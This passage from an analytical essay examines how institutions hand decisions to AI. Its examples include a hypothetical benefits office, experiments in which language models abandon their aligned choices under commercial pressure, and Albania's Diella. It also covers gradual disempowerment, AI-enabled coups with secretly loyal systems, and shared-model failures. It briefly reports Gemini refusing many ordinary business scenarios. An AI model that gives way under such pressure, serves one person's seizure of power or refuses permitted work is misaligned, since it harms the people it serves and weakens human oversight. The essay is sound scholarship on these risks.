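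Shariff builds the Authority Resolution Framework around mismatches like these, arguing that AI agents move the main point of leverage to whoever controls their objectives and permissions. The framework describes each right to decide by who acts, what they may do, what they may do it to, in which context and with what justification. A sixth element scores how far practice departs from the documents. The right must also match across five places: people's informal standing, the organisation's vocabulary, its written procedures, its software permissions and the outside world. An office could require an approval form for changing thresholds and still fail this test because its software accepts changes without the form.

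Shariff proposes estimating the score by comparing decision logs with the rules, mapping who consults whom, and interviewing staff. A separate audit would examine who designs the agents. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to confirm the result. Shariff had planned a pilot of this method but had not yet run it. For now, a list of mismatches is probably more useful than a score, because the office can use it to see which account to close.

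Suppose the benefits office's supplier provides two models, one that scores applications and a language model that summarises each file for the reviewer. The office's list might look like this:

| What someone could change | Who may, on paper | Who can, in practice | How reviewers would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained models | The supplier | The supplier, with any update | From the supplier, if the contract requires notice |
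| The instructions for the summaries | Head office | A contractor who maintains the text | Probably not at all |
| The 0.70 threshold | The head of benefits | The analyst and three other account holders | From a rise in refusals, if anyone counts them |
| The income data | The tax authority | The tax authority's database staff | From complaints |
| What the system may pay or stop by itself | The head of benefits | The administrator of the payment software | From a claimant whose money stops |
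| Whether the system runs | The head of benefits | The office's IT manager, the supplier and the company that hosts it | At once |

The data are easy to overlook because they come from outside. If the tax authority starts reporting a yearly bonus in the month the employer paid it, instead of spreading it over the year, some applicants will appear to earn too much to qualify, even though nobody at the benefits office has changed a setting. The instructions can have a similar effect on reviewers. A contractor who tells the language model to begin each summary with any sign of undeclared income changes what a reviewer reads first, and with 2.4 minutes per file she may read little else.

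The office can detect many of these changes, even unannounced ones, by running the same 100 closed files through the live system every night. Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 changes the outcome for 4 per cent of applications, so there is a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) that at least one of the 100 files gets a different outcome. If a change affects only one application in 200, the chance of detecting it falls to 39 per cent, and the office would need 500 files to raise that to 92 per cent. Language models can also word the same summary differently each time, so the office has to run each file several times before concluding that a setting has changed. It still needs a log to find out who made the change.

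Tighter control can delay urgent fixes. If a committee has to approve every edit, an analyst who discovers that the system is refusing everyone with a foreign bank account must wait for the committee's next meeting. The office could let her pause refusals immediately but require approval to restart them.

### What the supplier fixes in training

The office has less control over the trained models than over any other part of the system. Park uses the term "behavioural feasible set" for the range of recommendations that a customer can realistically get from a model by changing the wording of prompts.

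Each of the 20 business scenarios in Park's main experiment offered an "aligned" option, which fit values suppliers train for, such as safety, honesty or privacy, and another that served a legitimate business aim. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the managers can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Park gave each model each scenario 50 times in neutral terms, then 50 times with each of three added pressures: duty to shareholders, looming bankruptcy and strong competition. A reversal meant that a model mostly chose the aligned option in neutral terms but mostly chose the other once a pressure was added.

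| Model | Scenarios where it first favoured the aligned option | Aligned answers in those scenarios before pressure | Under pressure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment | 10 of 20 | 58% | 43% | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after alignment | 19 of 20 | 92% | 82% | 5 of 57 |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 100% | 74% | 15 of 60 |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 100% | 98% | 1 of 60 |

In Llama, Meta's open-weight model, alignment cut the reversal rate from 67 to 9 per cent. Most of the drop seems to come from the models' different starting points. Pressure moved the unaligned Llama's answers by 15 percentage points on average and the aligned one's by 10, but the unaligned model started close to an even split, where a small shift is enough to reverse an answer. GPT's answers moved by 26 points, and it reversed more often than the aligned Llama. Park's description of the commercial models as comparably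 or more rigid therefore fits Claude much better than GPT.

Park expresses the importance of the starting point in a formula. If a model chooses the aligned option with probability p, the smallest shift that brings it to an even split is

κ = ½ ln[1/(4p(1 − p))],

measured in nats, a unit of information. This is 0.02 when p is 0.6, 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99. Nobody outside the supplier can observe how large a shift the training allows, so the formula can rank scenarios by difficulty but cannot say in advance which ones will reverse. The aligned Llama followed the ranking: it reversed in two of the four scenarios that needed the smallest shift and in none of the nine that needed the largest.

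A company that switched suppliers would get different advice from the same prompts. In scenarios about harm to third parties, GPT reversed under seven of the nine pressures and Claude under one. Neither commercial model ever reversed on physical safety or honesty.

Not every reversal would have been good advice, because contaminated food is just as dangerous when bankruptcy looms. Park also kept the prompts short and used fairly small models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Llama with 8 billion parameters). Larger models, or detailed instructions about a company's duties, might give different results. Park left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer so many of the scenarios.

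A second experiment tested which interests the models favour. The unaligned and aligned versions of Llama each ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs. Alignment reduced the share of answers that put shareholders first from 69 to 28 per cent, and raised the share that put customers first from 8 to 42 per cent. The overall rankings stayed about as lopsided as before, so alignment had changed the model's priorities without making it neutral.

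The benefits office can run a better version of the first test, because benefits law often determines the right answer. It takes closed files and changes one fact that should reverse the outcome, such as a bank record showing that a payment was a loan and not income. If the recommendation stays the same, the office rewrites its own instructions. If the recommendation still doesn't change, either the supplier has to fix the model or people have to decide such cases. Park recommends repeating these tests whenever the supplier updates the model, and running them on competing products before signing a contract.

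Park also conjectures that managers who cannot agree on a trade-off, such as safety against speed, may welcome a system that always favours the same side, because they would no longer have to argue about it. They would then delegate the decisions where the supplier's values matter most, and might slowly lose the ability to settle such arguments themselves. Nobody has tested this yet.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

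In Albania, the people who build and run Diella, a government AI system, are under criminal investigation. The government launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot for its online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet member who would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

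Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that Rama justified the appointment by saying AI would reduce corruption and nepotism by limiting human discretion over tenders. He has also described a smaller role, in which Diella would eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate bids. The first description suggests that the system would have the final say on a contract, while the second could leave that decision with an official.

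Diella appears to have decided nothing so far. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that in September 2026, a year after the appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development. Its technical specifications were barely finished. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and a name. Another Albanian expert, Besmir Semanaj, told DW there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker.

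Diella, the virtual minister, has no ministry, staff or budget. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which manages the state's digital systems, developed Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority, according to Tirana Times. The presidential decrees that appointed the government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. AKSHI and Rama therefore control how Diella is configured, within limits that the two American companies set. Rama came close to saying so when he told a conference in Berlin, half jokingly, that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father".

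In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors obtained house arrest orders against AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi (Tirana Times, 2025). Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) summarises these allegations from reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists.

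These allegations are unproven. By August 2026 the director, her deputy and two technology company owners faced charges, but prosecutors had not indicted any of them. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used the platform itself for wrongdoing.

Whatever the courts decide, the case raises a difficulty for Rama's argument, because bidders can bribe the people who write the software's scoring criteria even though they cannot bribe the software. Suppose 200 officials each award ten contracts a year. A bidder who corrupts one official influences ten contracts, while a bidder who corrupts the person setting an automated system's criteria influences all 2,000. However, outsiders can inspect one published set of criteria much more easily than the private reasoning of 200 officials. The government has said that Diella's decisions will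 be auditable, but audits would protect people only if the auditors were independent of AKSHI and had access to both the decisions and a record of who changed the criteria.

Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees concerning Diella. The court refused in October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges found that Diella is a platform without legal personality, not a minister, and that using it cannot take public powers away from the officials who hold them. Those officials remain responsible for what they do through AI, and an institution must be able to suspend the system if someone might have manipulated the data.

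The court refused the request mainly on procedural grounds, such as that the decrees set no general rule, so the judges did not need their remarks about AI to decide the case. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

The ruling settles who has formal authority over tenders, but if AKSHI finishes the procurement system, whoever sets its criteria could still hold real authority. At present, Diella has a title but neither formal nor real authority, which is the reverse of the problem with the benefits office's software.

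Someone outside the institution may also be able to stop a system. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice were used for Diella, sued the government in February 2026 and asked the court to suspend the virtual minister until it ruled. She says her contract allowed their use only for the original digital assistant. The government rejects the claim. Anyone tracing who can switch off a system should therefore include the owners of whatever it uses under licence, such as images, databases and software.

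### When access to a system ends

A supplier has power over a customer if it can withdraw a system the customer cannot replace, even if it never does so. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. The proposed cutoff date was 12 November, 76 days later. Cursor's editor also works with other suppliers' models, so the company could offer those to users who relied on OpenAI's. An institution whose software works with only one supplier's model would have more trouble replacing a withdrawn model.

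Suppose the benefits office received the same notice and needed 180 days to hold a tender, test a new system and connect it to the payment software. It would be without a system for 104 days, or about 74 working days. If 1,000 applications arrive each working day and its reviewers can properly decide only 100, the backlog grows by 900 a day and reaches about 67,000. Such an office will accept almost any price or condition to keep its supplier. This suggests asking for a contractual notice period at least as long as the office needs to switch.

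A government can also force an institution to give up a system. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the order while the case continued.

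Each side objected to the other's control over the system. Officials argued that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Agencies that used Claude only to summarise documents stood to lose it too, though they had no part in the disagreement. A contract with the supplier would not have protected them, because the order came from their own government.

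Running an open-weight model on its own computers would protect the office against a supplier's withdrawal, because nobody could take back its copy. The office could also adjust the model's alignment. But it would have to employ engineers to maintain the model, and those engineers would gain much of the supplier's former authority to configure it. A government order to stop using the model would still apply.

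The office could instead keep a second supplier ready and test its system on a month of closed files. If the two systems disagree on 6 per cent of applications, switching would change 60 recommendations a day. Either system might be wrong in those cases, or the two might treat doubtful cases differently. Someone with authority over policy needs to review the disagreements before the switch, because during an emergency the technicians will probably connect whichever system works.

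### Whether people can still do the work

A plan to fall back on people assumes that they can still decide cases unaided. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres then did some examinations with the software and some without, depending on the date.

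The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the examinations that did use AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the original rate.

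The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The patients may also have differed, although a drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to the software pointing things out and looked less carefully when it was off. That would probably be easier to reverse, but it would be just as bad for patients examined without the software.

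Reviewing benefits files differs from looking for growths on a screen, so the size of the effect does not carry over, but the possibility of a similar effect still matters for the office's plans. The office's figure of 100 properly decided files a day assumes that each file takes 24 minutes. If reviewers who have spent three years checking recommendations now need 36 minutes to build a case from the evidence, five of them can decide only about 67 files a day. New staff may never have decided a file without a recommendation.

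The random files on which the office withholds the recommendation also give reviewers practice. The office should give each reviewer a mix of these cases, because someone who practises only on simple renewals will not be ready for a disputed disability claim.

### A fallback drill

A fallback drill switches the system off for a limited time and measures what the institution can do without it. Before holding one, the benefits office has to decide how much work it must get done without the system. It does not have to match the software's 1,000 decisions a day if most applicants can wait. Suppose 60 applications a day are urgent because the applicant has no money for food or is about to lose her home. At 24 minutes each, they take 1,440 of the reviewers' 2,400 minutes, and at 36 minutes they take 2,160. At 45 minutes they take 2,700, so some urgent cases will go unanswered.

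In the first drill, managers tell staff the date and keep the system running in the background so they can restore it quickly. Later drills should be unannounced and disconnect the system completely. Some dependencies appear only when it is disconnected. For example, the search tool for old files may need the same supplier's log-in. During a drill, staff sort the day's applications by urgency, decide as many as they can and leave the rest for the system to process that evening, so nobody waits more than an extra day.

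| Measure | How the office takes it | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to switch | From the order to stop until every reviewer can open the evidence and enter a decision | 90 minutes |
| Cases handled without the system | Completed decisions, with urgent ones counted separately | 65, including all 60 urgent cases |
| Error rate | Blind second decisions on the same files | 8 of 65 wrong, or 12% |

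The figures for time and cases are consistent. After losing 90 minutes, the five reviewers have 390 minutes left each, or 1,950 in total, which is enough to complete 65 files at 30 minutes a file. The error rate is much less certain, because eight errors in 65 files are compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 23 per cent. Four drills with similar results would narrow that range to between 9 and 17 per cent.

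To interpret an error rate of 12 per cent, the office needs to know the rate for similar cases on an ordinary day, measured the same way. Urgent cases may be harder than average, so a comparison with all applications could make the reviewers look worse than they are. If reviewers make twice as many errors on similar cases without the system, the office should have a second person check urgent refusals during an outage and allow extra time for this.

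A one-day drill is also little guide to how the office would manage in a second week without the system. Reviewers may get through the drill by working through lunch, but they cannot keep that up for long. At 65 decisions a day, an outage of ten working days would leave 9,350 applications unanswered, and some that could wait at first would have become urgent. The office might need to bring back retired staff, or pay existing claimants their usual amount until someone can review their renewals.

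Other faults are easy to fix. If most of the 90 minutes was spent finding passwords for the tax and housing records, giving each reviewer her own log-in would free enough time to review up to 15 more files on the first day of an outage.

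## What happens when many institutions hand over decisions

Courts, auditors and journalists helped to stop the automated debt demands in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, and they could do so because their work did not depend on the agencies' software. Suppose in a few years the tribunal uses an AI system to sort appeals, the audit office uses one to choose which agencies to examine, and the local newspaper uses one to choose which complaints to investigate. A claimant whom the benefits office wrongly refuses then has to get past four systems, including the office's own, and she meets fewer people who could take up her case.

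In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that changes like these, repeated across a whole society, could leave people with almost no influence over the economy, the state or culture. They call this "gradual disempowerment" and consider it an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

### The argument and its evidence

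Laws and elections are part of why institutions serve people, but Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that institutions have also needed people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. People who can withhold their work or money have some leverage even where their legal rights are weak. Culture has faced a similar constraint, since a belief that stopped its followers from feeding themselves would not have lasted long.

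Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general tendency. There is historical evidence for this premise, but researchers disagree about how strong the effect is.

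The next premise is a forecast that AI will become able to do most of the work, including the thinking, that institutions now need from people. A system that scores benefit applications falls far short of that, because the state still needs programmers, managers and taxpayers with jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect that, if the forecast is right, a state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour will have little incentive to represent them. It could also use AI to influence what they believe, which would make it harder for them to organise.

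Kulveit and colleagues think competition will push institutions to make this change, since a company or country that keeps people in its decisions may be slower and lose ground to rivals that don't. The evidence is partial. American factories that used more predictive analytics became more efficient and more centralised, and the software company that set out to double its output did so while human review declined. Neither case shows what happens to an organisation that keeps people in its decisions. The UAE's ministries have no competitors in passport renewal, but they are automating because their government set a target. If Goldfarb is right that AI can strengthen small independent units, competition may also reward some institutions that leave decisions with local people.

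Competitive pressure could start well before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams work faster or more cheaply than unaided people, they could win most of the contracts even if their work fits human values less well. Important work would then drift away from what people want while people were still doing part of it.

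The economy, the state and culture can normally correct one another, as when voters tax a monopoly or a newspaper exposes a minister. The final step of the argument is that this can fail. In a hypothetical country, companies replace most of their staff with AI, so income tax revenue shrinks. The government comes to rely on a few AI companies for revenue and hesitates to regulate them. Those companies' systems also produce most of the news and entertainment, which increasingly presents human judgement as slow and unsafe, and voters ask for people to make fewer decisions.

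Nobody has observed this whole chain. Some links have precedents, since governments are often lenient with industries they depend on, but the strength of the combined effect is a forecast. The same links could also keep a society stable, because voters who have money and good information can defend both. Kulveit and colleagues think that the danger would remain even if every AI system did what its designers intended, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for averting it.

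### Objections and replies

People own the companies, land and computers, and they could still own them after wages disappeared. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, uses this point to object in detail to the idea that people would lose control to AI. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems do earn wages, cheap new copies could drive those wages down, and a government could tax what was left at more than 50 per cent. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality among people, with a small group still firmly in control.

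Jan Kulveit replied that property and taxation both depend on a state willing to enforce them. Another participant added that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Kulveit also gave the example of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The office still collects in the king's name, but he can no longer spend the money.

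A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. That history weakens the argument that a loss of power can go unnoticed until it is complete. It still supports Kulveit's narrower point that someone can keep a legal title to income after losing control of it.

A second objection concerns the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies. If their systems were well aligned, they could ask for a truthful forecast of where their policies were leading, and it is hard to see why they would carry on if it showed them losing control. Kulveit replies that the outcome depends on whom a government's AI would serve. If it serves the state as an institution, the president may end up signing whatever it produces, much as the reviewers do in the benefits office. If it serves the president personally,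 the country is turning from a republic into a dictatorship, and other officials and citizens would resist. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answers that office-holders would foresee the first outcome and change the system's goals.

Truthful advice is also useful only if it is both offered and wanted. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and companies may drop honest systems that make them look bad. The notes raise this possibility as part of the best case for the other side, but express doubt that it would go far enough. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. A company could also keep an honest model for its own use.

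Another reason for doubt is that countries and companies might coordinate. Only a few lead in AI, governments can regulate companies, and rivals who deal with each other repeatedly have reason to keep their promises. But there may be more players, perhaps 20 leading companies spread over several rival blocs. Before trusting a promise made by another country's AI system, a government would need to inspect the system's training data and code, and the other country might refuse for fear of losing its lead. One of the paper's authors added that there is often no obvious way to divide the gains from cooperation. Some leaders might also accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a century before an AI system takes over their domain. Each such bargain would put more pressure on leaders who wanted to hold out.

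*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The scenario becomes more plausible if AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. That state may not last, since moderately trustworthy AI could help researchers improve alignment. 80,000 Hours' overview, *Gradual disempowerment*, reports disagreement about how serious the problem is and how it relates to alignment, but still considers it potentially very important.

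Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In it, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas new technologies have usually provoked political movements, backlash and conflict. The expectation that AI will take over could also change what people do long before it happens, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička calls a break in society caused by such expectations a "social singularity". The possibility of such a break makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not make the future safer, since the conflict could itself be very damaging.

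A slow decline would also leave time to respond, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats as a reason to postpone much of the work on the problem. The public agencies' records partly support both sides. People resisted Robodebt and the Dutch recoveries and won, but it took years, even with independent courts and journalists.

If a well-aligned AI system is less selfish and more competent than the people it replaces, refusing to hand it decisions could be a serious mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Someone who can no longer check a system's reasoning could still insist on outcomes such as clean water and a reliable pension. Whether that is enough depends on what she can do if the system stops providing them.

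### Little influence now, or none ever again

People can have very little influence for a time and still be able to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment, in which people may stay alive and even prosperous, from human extinction and from an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Disempowerment counts as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and have no realistic way of getting it back.

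Let H be the influence people have at a given moment, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Let F be a process that endangers this influence, such as widespread delegation to AI, and let E be its permanent loss. The chance of avoiding permanent loss once the process is under way is then

Q = P(not E | F).

A low H describes the present, while a low Q is a prediction about the future. Neither by itself shows that the loss has become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki do not offer a way to measure H, so the notation mainly helps distinguish the two claims.

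In two hypothetical countries, software settles 90 per cent of benefit decisions and officials rarely question it, so H is equally low in both. One country trains staff to decide cases unaided, keeps a second supplier ready and lets parliament change the system's goals. The other has dismissed its reviewers, and its parliament cannot find anyone who understands the system well enough to change it. Q is much higher in the first country. An institution can therefore make permanent loss of control less likely without taking back any decisions, for example by holding fallback drills.

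Sienicki and Sienicki think meaningful influence requires institutions through which people can shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements, but does not require people to supervise every action. A claim that people have permanently lost this ability needs separate evidence. If people still had not regained control by 2060, the loss would have been long, but calling it permanent would require explaining why they could not regain control in 2070.

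### Policy myopia as a possible route to permanence

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to explain how a temporary loss could become permanent. "Policy myopia" is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, larger problems. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention worsen this tendency by amplifying whatever causes the most outrage. Governments move money and experts into emergency response, and the people who understood long-term problems leave. Officials then hand more decisions to AI because they can no longer make them well, and the values built into those systems become harder to revise.

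The paper turns this into a model. Let C be people's capacity to challenge and change the AI's recommendations, and D the share of decisions that people delegate without deliberating. From one year to the next,

new C = C × (1 − δD − α),

where δ is the annual loss from full delegation and α is the further loss in years when people do not use their capacity. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so an institution that delegates everything loses 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year. The model reaches a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as formal ways to contest decisions, delay it to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term work delay it to about 38.

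Sahoo reports that a point of no return exists under slow, medium and fast rates of decline. This is much less informative than it sounds, because the equation allows capacity, C, to fall or stay level but never to rise. If training restored a tenth of the missing capacity each year, even full delegation would leave C at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.17), or 37 per cent of its original level, instead of sending it towards zero. The important question is whether real institutions can rebuild lost skills this fast, and Sahoo assumes that they cannot.

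The historical check is weak too. Sahoo reports that United States federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. The dollar amounts and percentages cannot both be right, since the federal budget runs to trillions of dollars. Even a real decline could have many causes besides lost expertise. Sahoo acknowledges that the model rests on uncertain parameters and a single country, and that it leaves out sudden political change. The model is best read as a speculative extension of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Sahoo's proposal to protect training and long-term planning from emergency cuts is still sensible, because an agency could benefit from it even if the model is wrong.

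### When a few people take control

The gradual scenario doesn't require anyone to intend the outcome, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a scenario in which someone seizes power deliberately. A person who wants to do this has always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn the public. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

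Suppose a president wants to stop benefit payments in districts that vote for the opposition. If the plan needs 20 officials, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If software does the work and only two people have to change its settings, the chance rises to 81 per cent, even though the president's formal powers are the same.

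Davidson and colleagues argue that such a seizure is easier if leaders deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally, if someone secretly builds such loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public, or if a small group has exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's. Better alignment does not remove this danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a system that faithfully pursues its users' goals will do so even when those goals are malicious, and that a few people controlling a sufficiently powerful system could dominate everyone else.

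Both scenarios can end with a small group in power. Some remedies work against both, but others help against one and are useless or dangerous against the other.

| Measure | Effect on gradual disempowerment | Effect on a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trained staff in essential posts | Preserves a way back | Preserves people who can refuse an order |
| Make AI systems obey whoever heads the institution | Keeps a person in charge of them | Makes the seizure easier |
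| Make AI systems refuse unlawful orders | Helps little if every step is lawful | Replaces part of the check that staff provided |
| Agree limits on delegation between competitors | Reduces the pressure to delegate | Helps mainly if the limits cover police and armed forces |
| Give everyone a share in AI companies' profits | Provides an income that does not depend on work | Does little |
| Give courts and parliament systems as capable as the government's | Helps them to object, but may lead them to delegate more | Prevents one group from having a large advantage |

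The sharpest conflict is over whom AI systems should obey. Someone who fears that institutions will drift away from human control may want every system to follow a named person's instructions. Davidson and colleagues give reason to think this is dangerous when that person commands an army. Requiring the system to obey the head of the institution only within the law, and letting courts see its instructions, would reduce that danger while keeping a person in charge.

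*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state could share the profits from AI by taxing it, giving everyone some of the money to invest, and letting them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision every year. But the scheme cannot protect people against a coup, because a group that seized power could cancel it.

### When institutions share the same model

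Many institutions can also lose control together because they buy the same few models. A hub that coordinates many units already has leverage over them, and a supplier can withdraw a system they all need. Another danger is that institutions using the same models tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that sharing a system can do harm even when the system is better than what it replaces and never breaks down. In their model, two employers hire from the same applicants, one after the other in random order. Each can use either its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of those made by the other employer's evaluators, or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Each employer may gain by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two can end up with worse hires overall than if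 both had kept their own evaluators.

In a simplified example, one applicant is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. An employer's own interviewers recognise her half the time, and the software recognises her 70 per cent of the time. If two employers rely on their own interviewers and the first to choose misses her, the second may still find her. But if both use the same software and it misses her, she is too far down its list for either to find her.

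| What the employers use | Chance that a given employer hires her | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own interviewers | 37.5% | 75% |
| One uses interviewers and the other uses software | 32.5% with interviewers, 52.5% with software | 85% |
| Both use the same software | 35% | 70% |

If both employers start with interviewers, the first to buy the software raises its chance of hiring the applicant from 37.5 to 52.5 per cent. The other employer's chance falls to 32.5 per cent, so it buys the software too. Each then has a 35 per cent chance, and both employers and the applicant are worse off than at the start. The applicant would do best if the employers used different methods, but neither employer wants to be the one that keeps the interviewers.

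If the software recognised her more than 75 per cent of the time, she would have a better chance with two employers sharing it than with two separate sets of interviewers. That threshold rises with the number of employers. With ten employers whose interviewers err independently, at least one would recognise her 99.9 per cent of the time, whereas ten copies of the same software would still give her a 70 per cent chance.

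Later studies suggest that buying from different suppliers solves only part of the problem. *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that process images, speech and text. Every available system failed on some people's data, and this happened more often than it would have if the systems had failed independently. Improving a single system rarely helped these people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

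These studies measure shared errors, and most of their data do not come from institutions making real decisions. They are still relevant to the benefits office's plan to keep a second supplier. A second supplier protects the office if the first withdraws, but not against a mistake that both systems make. The office can test for shared mistakes by giving both systems the same seeded errors and counting how many get past both. If each system misses 10 per cent and their mistakes are independent, about 1 per cent will get past both. If 8 per cent get past both, the second system adds very little protection.

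A shared supplier can also change many institutions' decisions at once. Park's experiments showed that alignment can change whose interests a model puts first. If a supplier made such a change to a model used by 1,000 companies, all of them would start receiving different advice without any board having discussed it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. A faulty update might lead 50 benefits offices to refuse the same kind of claimant in the same week, and offices that normally lend each other staff would all need help at the same time.

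### AI laboratories as a live case

AI laboratories make the models that other institutions share, and they are delegating some of that work to the models. In September 2026 Anthropic published results from its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development its Claude models carry out. According to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from under 1 per cent in February.

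"Leads" refers to work that people still supervise, at a level of automation that Anthropic labels AL4. The figure does not show who chose the research goals, how closely the supervisors check the results, or how often they change them. In the terms used for the benefits office, the supervisors keep formal authority, but the index cannot show how much real authority they have. A quarter of the work may also contain much more or much less than a quarter of the important decisions.

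Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model might give Claude too much credit, or miss work that people did in conversation and never wrote down. A constant bias could not easily turn a flat trend into a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent, but a change in the rating model between February and August might explain part of the rise. Outside researchers could check by rating a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. If they judged that Claude led 52 of 200 pieces of work, the true share would probably lie between about 20 and 33 per cent. They would also need to rate work from February by the same standard.

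The index is evidence of rapid delegation at one company, Anthropic, by its own measure. It fits the premise that competition rewards institutions that delegate, since a laboratory that did all its research by hand might fall behind its rivals. It is not evidence that Anthropic has lost control of its research or could not take the work back.

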